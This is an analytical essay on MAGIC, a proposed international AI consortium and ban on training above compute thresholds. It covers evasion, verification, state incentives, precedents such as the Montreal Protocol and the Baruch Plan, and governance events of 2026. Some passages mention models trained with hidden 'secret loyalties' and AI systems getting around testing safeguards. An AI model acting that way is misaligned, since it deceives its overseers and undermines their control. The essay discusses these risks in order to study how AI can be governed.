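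Some measured algorithmic progress may also depend on growth in compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it measures to two changes. Developers replaced an older network design, the LSTM, with the transformer, and they found a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. Both changes help more at larger scales, so the gains would slow if training runs stopped growing. But the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the result depends on extrapolating to 10²³. Even if the result holds, developers could use every gain available below 10²⁴ FLOP.

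It is less clear whether a limit would stop researchers from finding better methods. Researchers at the University of Chicago, writing for Epoch AI, found that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to eight H100s, or to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. These findings are compatible, since half of the innovations may account for much less than half of the progress. MAGIC's limit would be far looser than either of Barnett's, so by itself it would probably do little to slow research.

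MAGIC's proponents planned to respond to algorithmic improvement by lowering the compute threshold. Their draft treaty defines "algorithmic improvement" but does not restrict it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. They argue that without such a ban, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to train a dangerous model. They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 7.2, roughly two years of progress at the average rate.

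Scher and colleagues would enforce the research ban through intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the relevant skills. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms, some for covert projects and others for known laboratories, but these do not form a working system. Barnett acknowledges in *The Closing Window* (2026) that interviews would be much less useful if AI systems did the research.

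### Models already above the limit

There is no exact public count of models above 10²⁴ FLOP, but Epoch AI has counted models above higher and lower thresholds. By mid-2025 it had identified 33 public models above 10²⁵, and another 22 that might be. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found at least 324 above 10²³. The number of public models above 10²⁴ was therefore between 33 and a few hundred, and it will have grown since.

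xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, took about 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, or 460 times the 2023 limit. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still estimated that training compute for frontier language models was growing fivefold a year. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028.

Later proposals set different compute thresholds for banning AI training, several of which are compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., April 2025) proposed a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher than in the 2023 treaty. It also proposed limiting data centres to 10¹⁹ operations a second, a speed at which a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take more than three years. Scher and colleagues kept the 2023 treaty's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP and added monitoring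 from 10²². They acknowledge that several existing models already exceed the threshold, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴. Their agreement would allow continued use of such models and prohibit only new training.

Miotti's higher limit would disrupt fewer companies, but it would also permit much more capable systems than the 2023 treaty would, especially as methods improve. Scher and colleagues' limit is safer in that respect, but it would be harder to win support for because it would forbid a company to train a replacement for a model it already offers.

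### Ways around a limit on training

The formula for training compute covers pre-training, when a model learns to predict text. Since late 2024, developers have also relied heavily on reinforcement learning afterward. The model attempts problems many times, and training strengthens whatever led to a reward, such as a correct answer in mathematics. Epoch AI could not estimate the total compute for OpenAI's o1 and o3, two early models of this kind, and too few companies publish the data to establish a trend.

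An inspector would need to know which stages of training count toward the compute limit. The draft treaty's limit covers the compute required to "develop" a system, which would presumably include reinforcement learning. The MAGIC proposal refers to a "training run", so a developer might claim that each stage was a separate run. Scher and colleagues address this with a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training.

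Developers can also improve a model's answers without more training by letting it work longer on each problem. The draft treaty includes running a model in its definition of compute, but its thresholds cover only development. This method is getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance had fallen by a factor of five to ten each year. Barnett points out that if dangerous results still required a lot of computing, only large data centres could produce them, and inspectors might already be watching those. But inspectors would then have to monitor how people used models as well as how developers trained them.

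Distributed training would let a developer split a run among many networked sites, each of which could be too small for inspectors to monitor even if the whole run was far above the limit. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, though a competent developer might disguise the transfers. Large companies and smaller groups were still publishing better methods for distributed training in 2026.

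Models that are already public are the hardest to control. Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1 or Llama 3.1 405B and train it further using far less compute than the original training required. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A frontier model might need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The draft treaty's ban on possession would therefore be almost impossible to enforce for these models.

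A state that deleted every copy of a dangerous, unreleased model would still have no way to prove it to a rival. Training normally creates many copies on different chips, and developers save versions along the way. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and concludes that a ban has to take effect before anyone trains a dangerous model. MAGIC's supporters reached the same conclusion in 2023, though far fewer powerful models were in circulation then.

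### What inspectors could find

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, examined whether states could track newly made chips, monitor known ones and find hidden ones. They considered only technical feasibility, not law, politics or how the United States and China would check each other's work.

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies make them. Taiwan's TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, three firms supply the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today and will probably remain so for some years. This supports the MAGIC proposal's emphasis on manufacturing equipment. Export controls on finished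 chips are weaker because smugglers can move the chips without leaving formal records.

Inspectors would have to monitor known data centres continuously. The largest had computing power equivalent to 1.5 million H100s in November 2026. At 40% of full speed, it could perform 10²⁴ operations in less than half an hour, so annual inspections would be of little use. Inspectors would also need to distinguish forbidden training from permitted use without seeing all of a company's secrets.

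*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes one way to detect undeclared training runs. Equipment at the edge of a data centre would record a short, timestamped digital fingerprint of all data going in or out. If asked later, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched those fingerprints. An undeclared run would leave traffic that the operator could not explain. The method applies only to data centres that inspectors know about. If states did not trust any such system, they could still switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm it, but they would lose the benefits of using existing AI.

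Hidden data centres are the main weakness. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. They expect many of the others could be traced too, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't necessarily reveal where it is. Epoch AI's survey of large data centres, based on public sources, had located only 15% of the chips.

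Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. These need large cooling towers, which look out of place beside a fairly small building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container. In one test, a program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Electricity records have a similar limitation, since many ordinary businesses use as much power as a small data centre.

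These results assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state that tried hard might conceal 10,000 H100s, and they could not rule out 100,000. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can, but there is little public evidence of how much better they are.

The 2023 limit is well below what satellites can detect. At 40% of full speed, 1,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month, and 100 would take less than ten months. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 100 would cost around $3 million. A small company could afford to break the ban with hardware that fits in a single shipping container, though its model would be trained with far less compute than the frontier models of 2026.

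Scher and colleagues would prohibit any group of more than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but about 60 groups of that size, linked efficiently by distributed training, could do it in a month. Finding these groups would depend mainly on sales records, informants and whistleblowers, but small sites employ few people who could report them.

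## Why would states join, and would they comply?

Hausenloy and colleagues set political feasibility aside, so they describe what MAGIC would offer its members but do not consider whether this would persuade any particular government to join, or what would happen if the United States refused. The plan depends first on the governments with the most to give up. The paper's conclusion briefly suggests that the ban might begin with national moratoriums in the United States and a few other countries that oversee most advanced development, followed by a treaty that builds on them.

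### What members would gain and outsiders would lose

The main reason to join is to gain a say over AI. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that developing countries cannot restrain global technology companies on their own, although dangerous systems might harm them most. As members of MAGIC, they could influence a technology they would otherwise only receive. Members would also share MAGIC's scientific results and, later, the profits from general-purpose systems, and everyone would face a lower risk of catastrophe. Miotti and Wasil add that members would have access to MAGIC's technical expertise. States that stayed out would face export controls on advanced hardware and diplomatic pressure such as sanctions.

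If the major developers stopped racing, states that had not joined would be safer too, so a state might wait for others to accept the ban. Only the benefits that MAGIC could withhold from non-members, such as chips, expertise and profits, would reward a state for joining.

The penalties would affect countries unevenly. Export controls hurt countries that import chips, and American companies design most of the leading chips, so the controls could put pressure on almost any country except the United States. China has already borne part of the penalty, because the United States has restricted its access to advanced chips since October 2022. An offer to relax those restrictions might persuade China's government more than a threat to impose them, although inspectors would then have more chips to track.

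Hausenloy and colleagues would limit access to the most advanced research, as a compromise between broad membership and secrecy. They expect states without access to accept this because those states would still benefit economically and be safer.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gives some support to that expectation. It allows five states to keep nuclear weapons, while the others agree not to acquire them in return for help with civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five will pursue disarmament. Almost every country has joined, despite the unequal terms. But India, Pakistan and Israel never signed. India and Pakistan built weapons, and by most accounts Israel did too. North Korea signed, withdrew in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later.

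The compromise also weakens the main reason for states to join MAGIC. A government without access to the research would have little basis for judging whether a system was safe, or whether the states with access were using it for their own benefit. Its influence would depend largely on voting rules that nobody has written.

### Can the benefits be shared at almost no cost?

Hausenloy and colleagues argue that MAGIC could distribute its advances equitably because sharing information with one more user costs little or nothing. This is true of published discoveries such as AlphaFold's predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, which Google DeepMind and its partners put in a free database. A laboratory in one country can use them without leaving less for a laboratory in another.

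It is less true of what comes after a discovery. The design of a promising drug is information, but a health service still needs clinical trials, factories and doctors before it can treat anyone with the drug. Countries that already have these would benefit first.

Computing capacity is harder still to share. Trained models are easy to copy, but MAGIC could not safely give copies to its members, so they would have to rely on computers that it controlled. Computing time used by one member would be unavailable to the others. The computing could also be very expensive. Anthropic alone had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

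Dividing the profits would require a formula, and Hausenloy and colleagues say only that the distribution should be equitable. Equal shares for each country would give Luxembourg as much as India. If every country joined, shares based on population would give India and China together about a third of the money. Shares based on contributions would favour rich countries. Under equal or population-based shares, the United States, home to most of the leading companies, would probably do worse than it does now.

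Members cannot share a military advantage equally, because it stops being an advantage once they all have it. If a government wants AI mainly to stay ahead of a rival, MAGIC could offer it only an assurance that the rival would not get ahead. That assurance might be very valuable, but only if the government believed it.

Delayed benefits weaken the case for joining. Miotti wrote in 2023 that MAGIC would share its breakthroughs only after proving them safe. Members would give up advanced development at once, but some of the promised benefits would come only after a kind of proof that researchers do not yet know how to produce.

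### An illustrative calculation

This example uses invented numbers to show how these incentives interact. Two states are competing to build a powerful system, and the winner receives a prize worth 100. If there is a catastrophe, each state loses 200 and neither receives a prize. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if they race and 2% if they both join MAGIC, which gives each state half the prize.

The expected value of joining, meaning the average result weighted by probability, is:

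(0.98 × 50) − (0.02 × 200) = 45

For a state that would win the race with probability p if there were no catastrophe, the expected value of racing is:

(0.90 × p × 100) − (0.10 × 200) = 90p − 20

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Join MAGIC for half the prize | 45 |
| Race with an 80% chance of winning | 52 |
| Race with a 70% chance of winning | 43 |
| Race with a 30% chance of winning | 7 |
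| Race with a 20% chance of winning | −2 |
| Join, then cheat in secret without being caught | 85 |

A state does better by joining MAGIC if its chance of winning the race is below about 72%. A leading state that thinks its chance is higher stays out, even though the two states' combined payoff would be 90 from MAGIC and only 50 from a race.

An unequal split could solve this. If a leader with an 80% chance of winning received 60% of the prize, it would get about 55 from MAGIC, slightly more than from racing. Its rival would get about 35, far better than −2. But other members might not see a larger share for the strongest state as the equitable distribution that Hausenloy and colleagues promise.

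Whether the leader should join also depends on how dangerous it thinks a race is. A leader with an 80% chance of winning, offered half the prize, should join if it thinks the risk of catastrophe in a race is above 12.5%. Two governments with the same values and the same lead could therefore make opposite choices if they believed different experts.

### The leading state

The United States is the hardest country to persuade because it has the leading AI companies and would give up the most. The threat of export controls also has little force against it. MAGIC would have to offer it a large reduction in risk, a generous share of the benefits, or some protection from its rivals.

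*Towards mutually assured cooperation* argues that a front-runner soon looks like a threat to everyone else, and that rivals who fear permanent subordination may consider a military attack before it is too late. Early cooperation, it argues, would be the easiest way to prevent this. In the example, suppose that racing carries an additional 5% risk of a war as bad as a catastrophe. The total risk is then 15%, and the value of racing for a leader with an 80% chance of winning falls from 52 to 38, so the leader should join.

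This argument holds only if the leader takes the threat seriously. The same essay points out that states may recognise a decisive AI capability only in hindsight, which could make rivals nervous early but could also mean they never agree on when to act. It also claims the economic gains from AI are similar whether or not states cooperate. That might be true for the world as a whole, but not necessarily for the leader, which would have to share gains it might otherwise keep.

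### The runner-up

In the example, a state with a 30% chance of winning gains 38 by joining. On these numbers, China should be much keener on MAGIC than the United States, provided the ban stops the American companies.

The calculation leaves out some good reasons for China to hesitate. A ban would begin while American developers were ahead, and their staff would keep their expertise. If the ban later collapsed, China might have lost years it could have spent catching up. China would also have to admit inspectors to its data centres and trust an institution that might depend heavily on American researchers and chips. It might reasonably prefer a temporary limit that it could leave, or ask the United States to stop first.

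### States without frontier developers

Most countries have no realistic chance of winning an AI race. If others race, such a state faces the whole risk with no chance of the prize, and its expected value is −20. If the leading states join MAGIC, its expected value rises to −4, even if it receives nothing. It should therefore want the agreement to exist, but it could get this improvement without signing.

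MAGIC would still need such states, because a developer could move to any country outside the ban. Membership would require little of most of them at first, since they have no large training runs to stop. Access to medical discoveries or computing capacity could be enough to persuade them to join. But the United States and China now offer partnerships that don't require waiting for a proof of safety.

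### The temptation to cheat

A state might join MAGIC so that its rival stops, then train a forbidden system in secret. Suppose that cheating guarantees the prize, and that the risk of catastrophe is 5% because there is only one hurried project. If nobody catches the cheat, the expected value is:

(0.95 × 100) − (0.05 × 200) = 85

This is nearly twice the value of complying. If a state caught cheating gets nothing, cheating is worse than complying only when the chance of detection is above about 47%. If sanctions leave it with a loss of 50 instead, the threshold falls to about 30%. In either case, inspectors have to find the project before it succeeds, since a state that already had a decisive system might be able to ignore the penalty.

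Inspectors would be more likely to detect a serious attempt to overtake everyone else than a small hidden site, because such an attempt would need far more hardware and staff.

Fear of cheating can also break an agreement that nobody intends to violate. A state that complies while its rival successfully cheats gets no prize and still bears the 5% risk, for an expected value of −10. For the leader, with a 70% chance of winning the race, the expected value is 45 from joining and 43 from racing, so it should refuse to join if it thinks its rival is more than about 4% likely to cheat successfully. The runner-up, with a 30% chance of winning, should join unless it puts that likelihood above about 69%. Inspections would therefore matter more to the leader than to its rival, at least in this example.

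States would also have to keep complying after a change of government. A president who accepted the ban might be succeeded by one who thought it was a mistake, and by then the country might have learned useful methods from MAGIC. Membership can be a step toward breaking the rules, as it was for North Korea, which withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Do the precedents support MAGIC?

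Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Every UN member has ratified it. Miotti used the precedent again in *The AI Ban We Need* (2025), citing the recovery of the ozone layer alongside his case for prohibiting superintelligence.

The Montreal Protocol shows that inducements can work. Its parties agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that did not join. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for the change. MAGIC's proposed export controls and shared benefits follow the same pattern, although nobody has worked out their terms in as much detail.

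Limiting CFCs was economically much easier, however, than capping training compute would be. CFCs were a small part of the economy, and manufacturers expected to develop substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, supported international limits in 1986. The US government estimated that the health benefits would far exceed the costs, so the leading state had good reason to act. A cap on training compute would restrict what the leading AI companies sell, and the safer designs that might replace their models do not yet exist.

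Monitoring was also easier, because banned emissions could be detected in the air, while a secret AI training run leaves no comparable trace in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, using air measurements taken hundreds of kilometres away. The Chinese government took action, and emissions fell again.

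The second precedent is much weaker. Hausenloy and colleagues write that TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, allowed developing countries to obtain and produce lifesaving medicines. Its main effect was nearly the opposite, because the agreement, in force since 1995, requires most members to grant 20-year patents on medicines. Indian companies could supply cheap HIV drugs in the early 2000s largely because India had until 2005 to introduce such patents.

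TRIPS allows a government to license production without the patent holder's consent, and in 2001 members confirmed their right to do so to protect public health. But the licences were mainly for domestic supply, so they were of little use to countries without drug factories. Members agreed on an exception in 2003, but for well over a decade its only completed use was a Canadian company's shipments of HIV medicine to Rwanda. This suggests that a right to share a technology may not help a country much if it cannot make or pay for the technology.

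TRIPS is a more useful precedent for getting states to join, because many developing countries disliked its patent rules but accepted them as part of a larger agreement that gave them access to export markets. MAGIC's supporters could try to tie the AI ban to something governments already want, such as trade or security guarantees. They would probably need the United States to offer it.

The closest precedent for Hausenloy and colleagues' proposal, which they do not discuss, is the plan that the American representative Bernard Baruch presented in June 1946. He proposed an international authority that would control all dangerous atomic work and have the exclusive right to research atomic explosives. The authority could inspect any country, and no state could use a veto to escape punishment. The United States would dispose of its bombs once the system was working.

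The Soviet Union instead wanted a ban and the destruction of existing weapons before controls. It also distrusted an authority in which the United States would have more allies. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet government could veto the plan in the Security Council, and it went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

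The failure of the Baruch Plan is a reason not to rely too heavily on the illustrative calculation. The Soviet Union, then the runner-up, rejected the plan even though it was far behind, partly because it expected to catch up and feared that the agreement would fix its inferior position. The dispute over who should give up what first would arise again with MAGIC. The draft treaty puts the ban first and the agency later, which is close to the sequence the Soviets proposed. The United States would have to give up its lead before it knew what institution would replace it.

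### What governments did instead

States missed the first step in Miotti and Wasil's timetable. Most of the major AI powers were supposed to have signed a treaty by November 2024, but by then no country had imposed even a national cap.

The nearest American measure was President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023. It required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed moratorium threshold, but did not prohibit any. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Miotti and Wasil suggested basing a national cap on an executive order, which could have been revoked in the same way.

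The Trump administration then made American leadership in AI an explicit goal. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, urged countries to treat AI as an opportunity rather than something to restrict. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) describes his alternative, which he called "innovation sovereignty", built on partnerships among free-market economies. In September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He said AI was bigger than the industrial revolution and that he would not stifle its growth.

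These statements rule out MAGIC for now, but the US government has not refused all cooperation. Later that week Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). In November the two leaders agreed that humans should remain involved in major military decisions that use AI, but neither government explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

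An incident channel requires very little from each side, and neither has to stop anything. It could still help with a later agreement, because if officials used it honestly during a real incident, each government would learn something about whether it could believe the other.

China is more willing to support international institutions. It does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, with 29 founding members including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan. Xi presented it as an answer to the demands of the Global South. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that China also promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years.

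The new intergovernmental AI cooperation organization is a direct alternative to what MAGIC would offer countries without frontier developers. It gives them training and membership now, and its reported terms do not include a ban. At the launch, UN Secretary-General Guterres said that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His demand that every nation have a seat at the table fits MAGIC's broad membership but is hard to reconcile with MAGIC's plan to restrict the most important research to a few.

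European governments want binding rules. The EU's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risks, and requires its developer to assess and reduce them. In September 2026 the European Commission and the leaders of 21 countries called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Within days 26 countries had joined the call, according to *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (Perspektif, 2026), but neither the United States nor China was among them.

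The signatories based their appeal on AI systems' recent behaviour as well as future dangers. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) refers to capable systems getting around testing safeguards and exploiting vulnerabilities. But testing and oversight are much closer to the evaluators' consortium than to MAGIC. In November, the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) supported building advanced AI that is safe and "widely available to all". Governments that want wide access are unlikely to start by closing every project but one.

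Britain's position has changed the most since 2025, when it and the United States declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI was nearing a tipping point at which it could improve itself without human direction. He proposed a "Manchester Compact" and wants the G20, a group of the largest economies, to sign it at a summit in November 2027.

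*We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out four parts for the compact. People would be able to tell when AI was going wrong and step in. Developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts would check how developers managed those risks. AI would serve purposes such as science and medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Britain would also let other countries use the expertise of its AI Security Institute, the successor to the institute it launched at Bletchley.

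Burnham's warning resembles Miotti's, but his remedy is much milder. The published outline contains no compute cap, ban or joint laboratory. Governments could eventually interpret its demand that humans stay in control as grounds for limiting self-improving systems. For now, companies would be expected to accept checks while they continue development.

The compact also needs American agreement, since the United States belongs to the G20. Trump posted in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The same report puts the annual budget of the American counterpart to Britain's institute at about $10 million, roughly an eighth of the British institute's.

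### How the incentives have moved since 2023

A strict cap would cost the leading companies far more now than in 2023. Fortune reported that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. A strict cap would prevent companies from replacing models that already bring in billions of dollars, whereas in 2023 it could be described mainly as a limit on future products. The companies' investors and customers would press governments to resist it.

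Some company leaders nevertheless want governments to coordinate. Xinhua reports that several in the American industry recently called for a coordinated slowdown because AI might start improving itself and humans might lose control of it. This fits the example above, since a company keeps its position if its competitors slow down too. MAGIC would go further than a slowdown, though, by taking the most advanced work away from the companies.

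The gap in computing power probably makes the United States more confident of winning. Epoch AI, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. This compares two sites, not the two countries' total computing power, and better training methods could offset some of the difference. But a government that sees a gap this wide may well put its chance of winning closer to 80% than 70%, which in the example is enough to keep it from joining.

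Evidence of danger could make the United States more willing to join. Britain's AI Security Institute told Burnham that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If American officials came to share that view, they could decide that the risk outweighs the advantage of their lead. A serious accident might persuade them sooner than another report would.

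Public opinion favours caution, as it did in 2023. Miotti and Wasil cited an American poll in which 82% preferred slowing AI down and a British poll in which 78% supported a "global watchdog". The polls asked different questions and each covered only one country, but their summary presents the results as the views of both publics. Groups campaigning for stronger AI policy commissioned or ran the polls.

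More recent polls come from organisations with less of a stake in the issue. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought development was too slow. In a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026, reported by Our World in Data, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A president who supported limits would therefore have voters' support, at least at first.

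These answers do not show that Americans would support MAGIC. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might still object to sharing the technology with China, or to losing improvements in a product they use at work. Voters also weigh their concern about AI against prices, jobs and the other issues that decide elections. Trump rejected international control in September 2026, when most voters were worried about AI, which suggests he did not expect to lose much support over it.

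## Would a single consortium hold too much power or slow research down?

Two objections to MAGIC would apply even if the main AI powers joined it and kept to the ban. MAGIC would control the most capable AI systems in the world, and nobody outside it would have anything comparable, so whoever controlled the consortium might be able to dominate everyone else. Research might also go slowly or badly without competitors.

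### How control could go wrong

A ruler normally depends on soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI systems that could do their work would weaken that check. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from the research non-profit Forethought, argues that a monopoly would make the problem worse. No rival would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose abuse. The project would also have no commercial reason to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world would have much weaker AI to protect its interests.

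One member state could gain control of MAGIC without breaking any rule. A government that supplied most of the money, chips and scientists would have great influence over what MAGIC built and who could use it, and the MAGIC proposal has no voting rules to limit that influence.

Staff or leaders could also take control from within. Forethought is particularly worried about "secret loyalties", where someone trains a model to serve a person or group while it appears to behave normally. With only one project, few outsiders would have the skill and access to find such a loyalty, and MAGIC's secrecy rules could make one even harder to find.

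The host state could use its police and soldiers to seize the facility, or cut off its electricity. Hausenloy and colleagues propose choosing a neutral country, which makes a seizure less likely but gives the other members no way to reverse one. In 1956 Egypt nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal, which British and French investors largely owned. Britain and France invaded but failed to get it back. A small host like Singapore might be less tempted to seize MAGIC, but it would struggle to defend the site against a larger country.

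Finally, the ban could outlast the danger that justified it. If researchers found a safe way to build advanced AI, MAGIC's members would still profit from being the only sellers, and MAGIC would advise on whether to let others in. Keeping the ban for profit would be the hardest abuse to recognise, because a self-interested regulator could give the same reason for it as an honest one.

### Is the alternative any better?

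Defenders of a consortium reply that without one, a few companies or a single government would hold the power. Hausenloy and colleagues consider even an imperfect international body better than a small group of companies making decisions in private. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the United States already controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%.

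American officials have also considered putting development under government control. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites a formal recommendation for a "Manhattan Project" from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The paper also argues that foreign spies have almost certainly penetrated the leading laboratories. A national project would answer to one president, and other countries would have no vote.

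The US government already exercises some of this power over private companies. In June 2026 the Commerce Department cited a cybersecurity risk and used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide, according to Fortune (2026). Weeks later, officials pressed OpenAI to limit early access to its GPT-5.6 models to partners the government had vetted. Brad Smith of Microsoft complained to Fortune of "regulation without transparent or complete rules".

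These cases support the defenders' reply, because one government decided what customers in every other country could use. They also count against MAGIC, because a government that can withdraw a company's models from the world market might do the same to a consortium that depends on that country's chips or data centres.

The reply is strongest against a national project. It is weaker against several regulated companies, because they can watch one another and a government can punish each one separately. It also depends on MAGIC having more oversight than those companies do. Hausenloy and colleagues promise this but do not describe a court, an independent inspector or a procedure for removing MAGIC's leaders.

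### What rivals contribute

Hausenloy and colleagues concede that centralising and suppressing safety research could "prove to be inefficient and limit innovation". They expect a variety of approaches and research groups would make faster progress on safety. The concession is awkward because slower safety research would lengthen the halt at GPT-4's level.

Managers of a single laboratory have to choose which designs to fund, and if they choose badly, there may be nobody working on the right one. They also have less reason to admit a mistake when no competitor is doing better. Forethought adds that competitors can improve one another's safety. Competitors look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear more responsible, and may build safer products if customers want and can recognise them.

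In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (Thierer, 2023), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, calls proposals for global control of AI "both unwise and unlikely to work". He was writing in June 2023, before the MAGIC proposal appeared, and mainly about the philosopher Nick Bostrom's ideas for preventing technological catastrophe.

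Thierer argues that people learn to use a technology safely through trial and error, which restrictions prevent. He cites historians who think regulation stopped American engineers from using trial and error to improve nuclear power and other technologies. Restrictions also affect beneficial work, since the same research can serve good and bad ends. A robotic exoskeleton could make a soldier more dangerous or help a paralysed person walk. Scientists who feared losing trade secrets to inspectors might avoid such research.

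Thierer also thinks that enforcing global control would create a new danger. Bostrom had considered worldwide surveillance as a last resort against catastrophic technologies, and Thierer replies that it would make repressive control of communication and movement possible. He quotes another writer's view that global totalitarianism is itself an existential risk.

Thierer's objection applies less directly to MAGIC, which would begin by watching large data centres rather than everyone. But as training methods improved, inspectors would have to look at smaller groups of chips, and Scher and colleagues already set their limit at 16 H100s. A ban that began with a few dozen companies could eventually require surveillance of ordinary businesses and researchers, so the objection would grow stronger the longer MAGIC took to produce safe AI.

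His argument from trial and error has a limit, which he partly accepts. He allows that some precautionary regulation may be necessary for autonomous weapons, whose risks he considers tangible, irreversible and catastrophic. MAGIC's supporters put AGI in that category. If they are right, the first serious error could leave nobody able to learn from it, but the ban would give up years of medical and scientific progress for very little benefit if they are wrong.

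The main reply to this objection is that competition also rewards developers for cutting corners on safety. Even without the safety tax, a company that delays a release to finish its tests may lose its lead. Competition among scientists with different ideas is the useful kind, and a government could fund it without a race to sell products.

### Bengio's network of laboratories

Yoshua Bengio proposed something close to this in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), published a month before the MAGIC paper. He wanted a group of democracies to fund several non-profit laboratories that would be independent of their governments. The laboratories would build AI to defend humanity against "rogue" systems, dangerous AIs that pursue harmful goals, whether or not a person set those goals. Their rules would forbid using AI for military or economic dominance.

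An umbrella organisation would set safety standards and might pool computing power and some funding. The laboratories would share their discoveries with one another but withhold many from the public, so that attackers could not design ways around the defences. They would pass safe applications, such as medical ones, to universities and companies.

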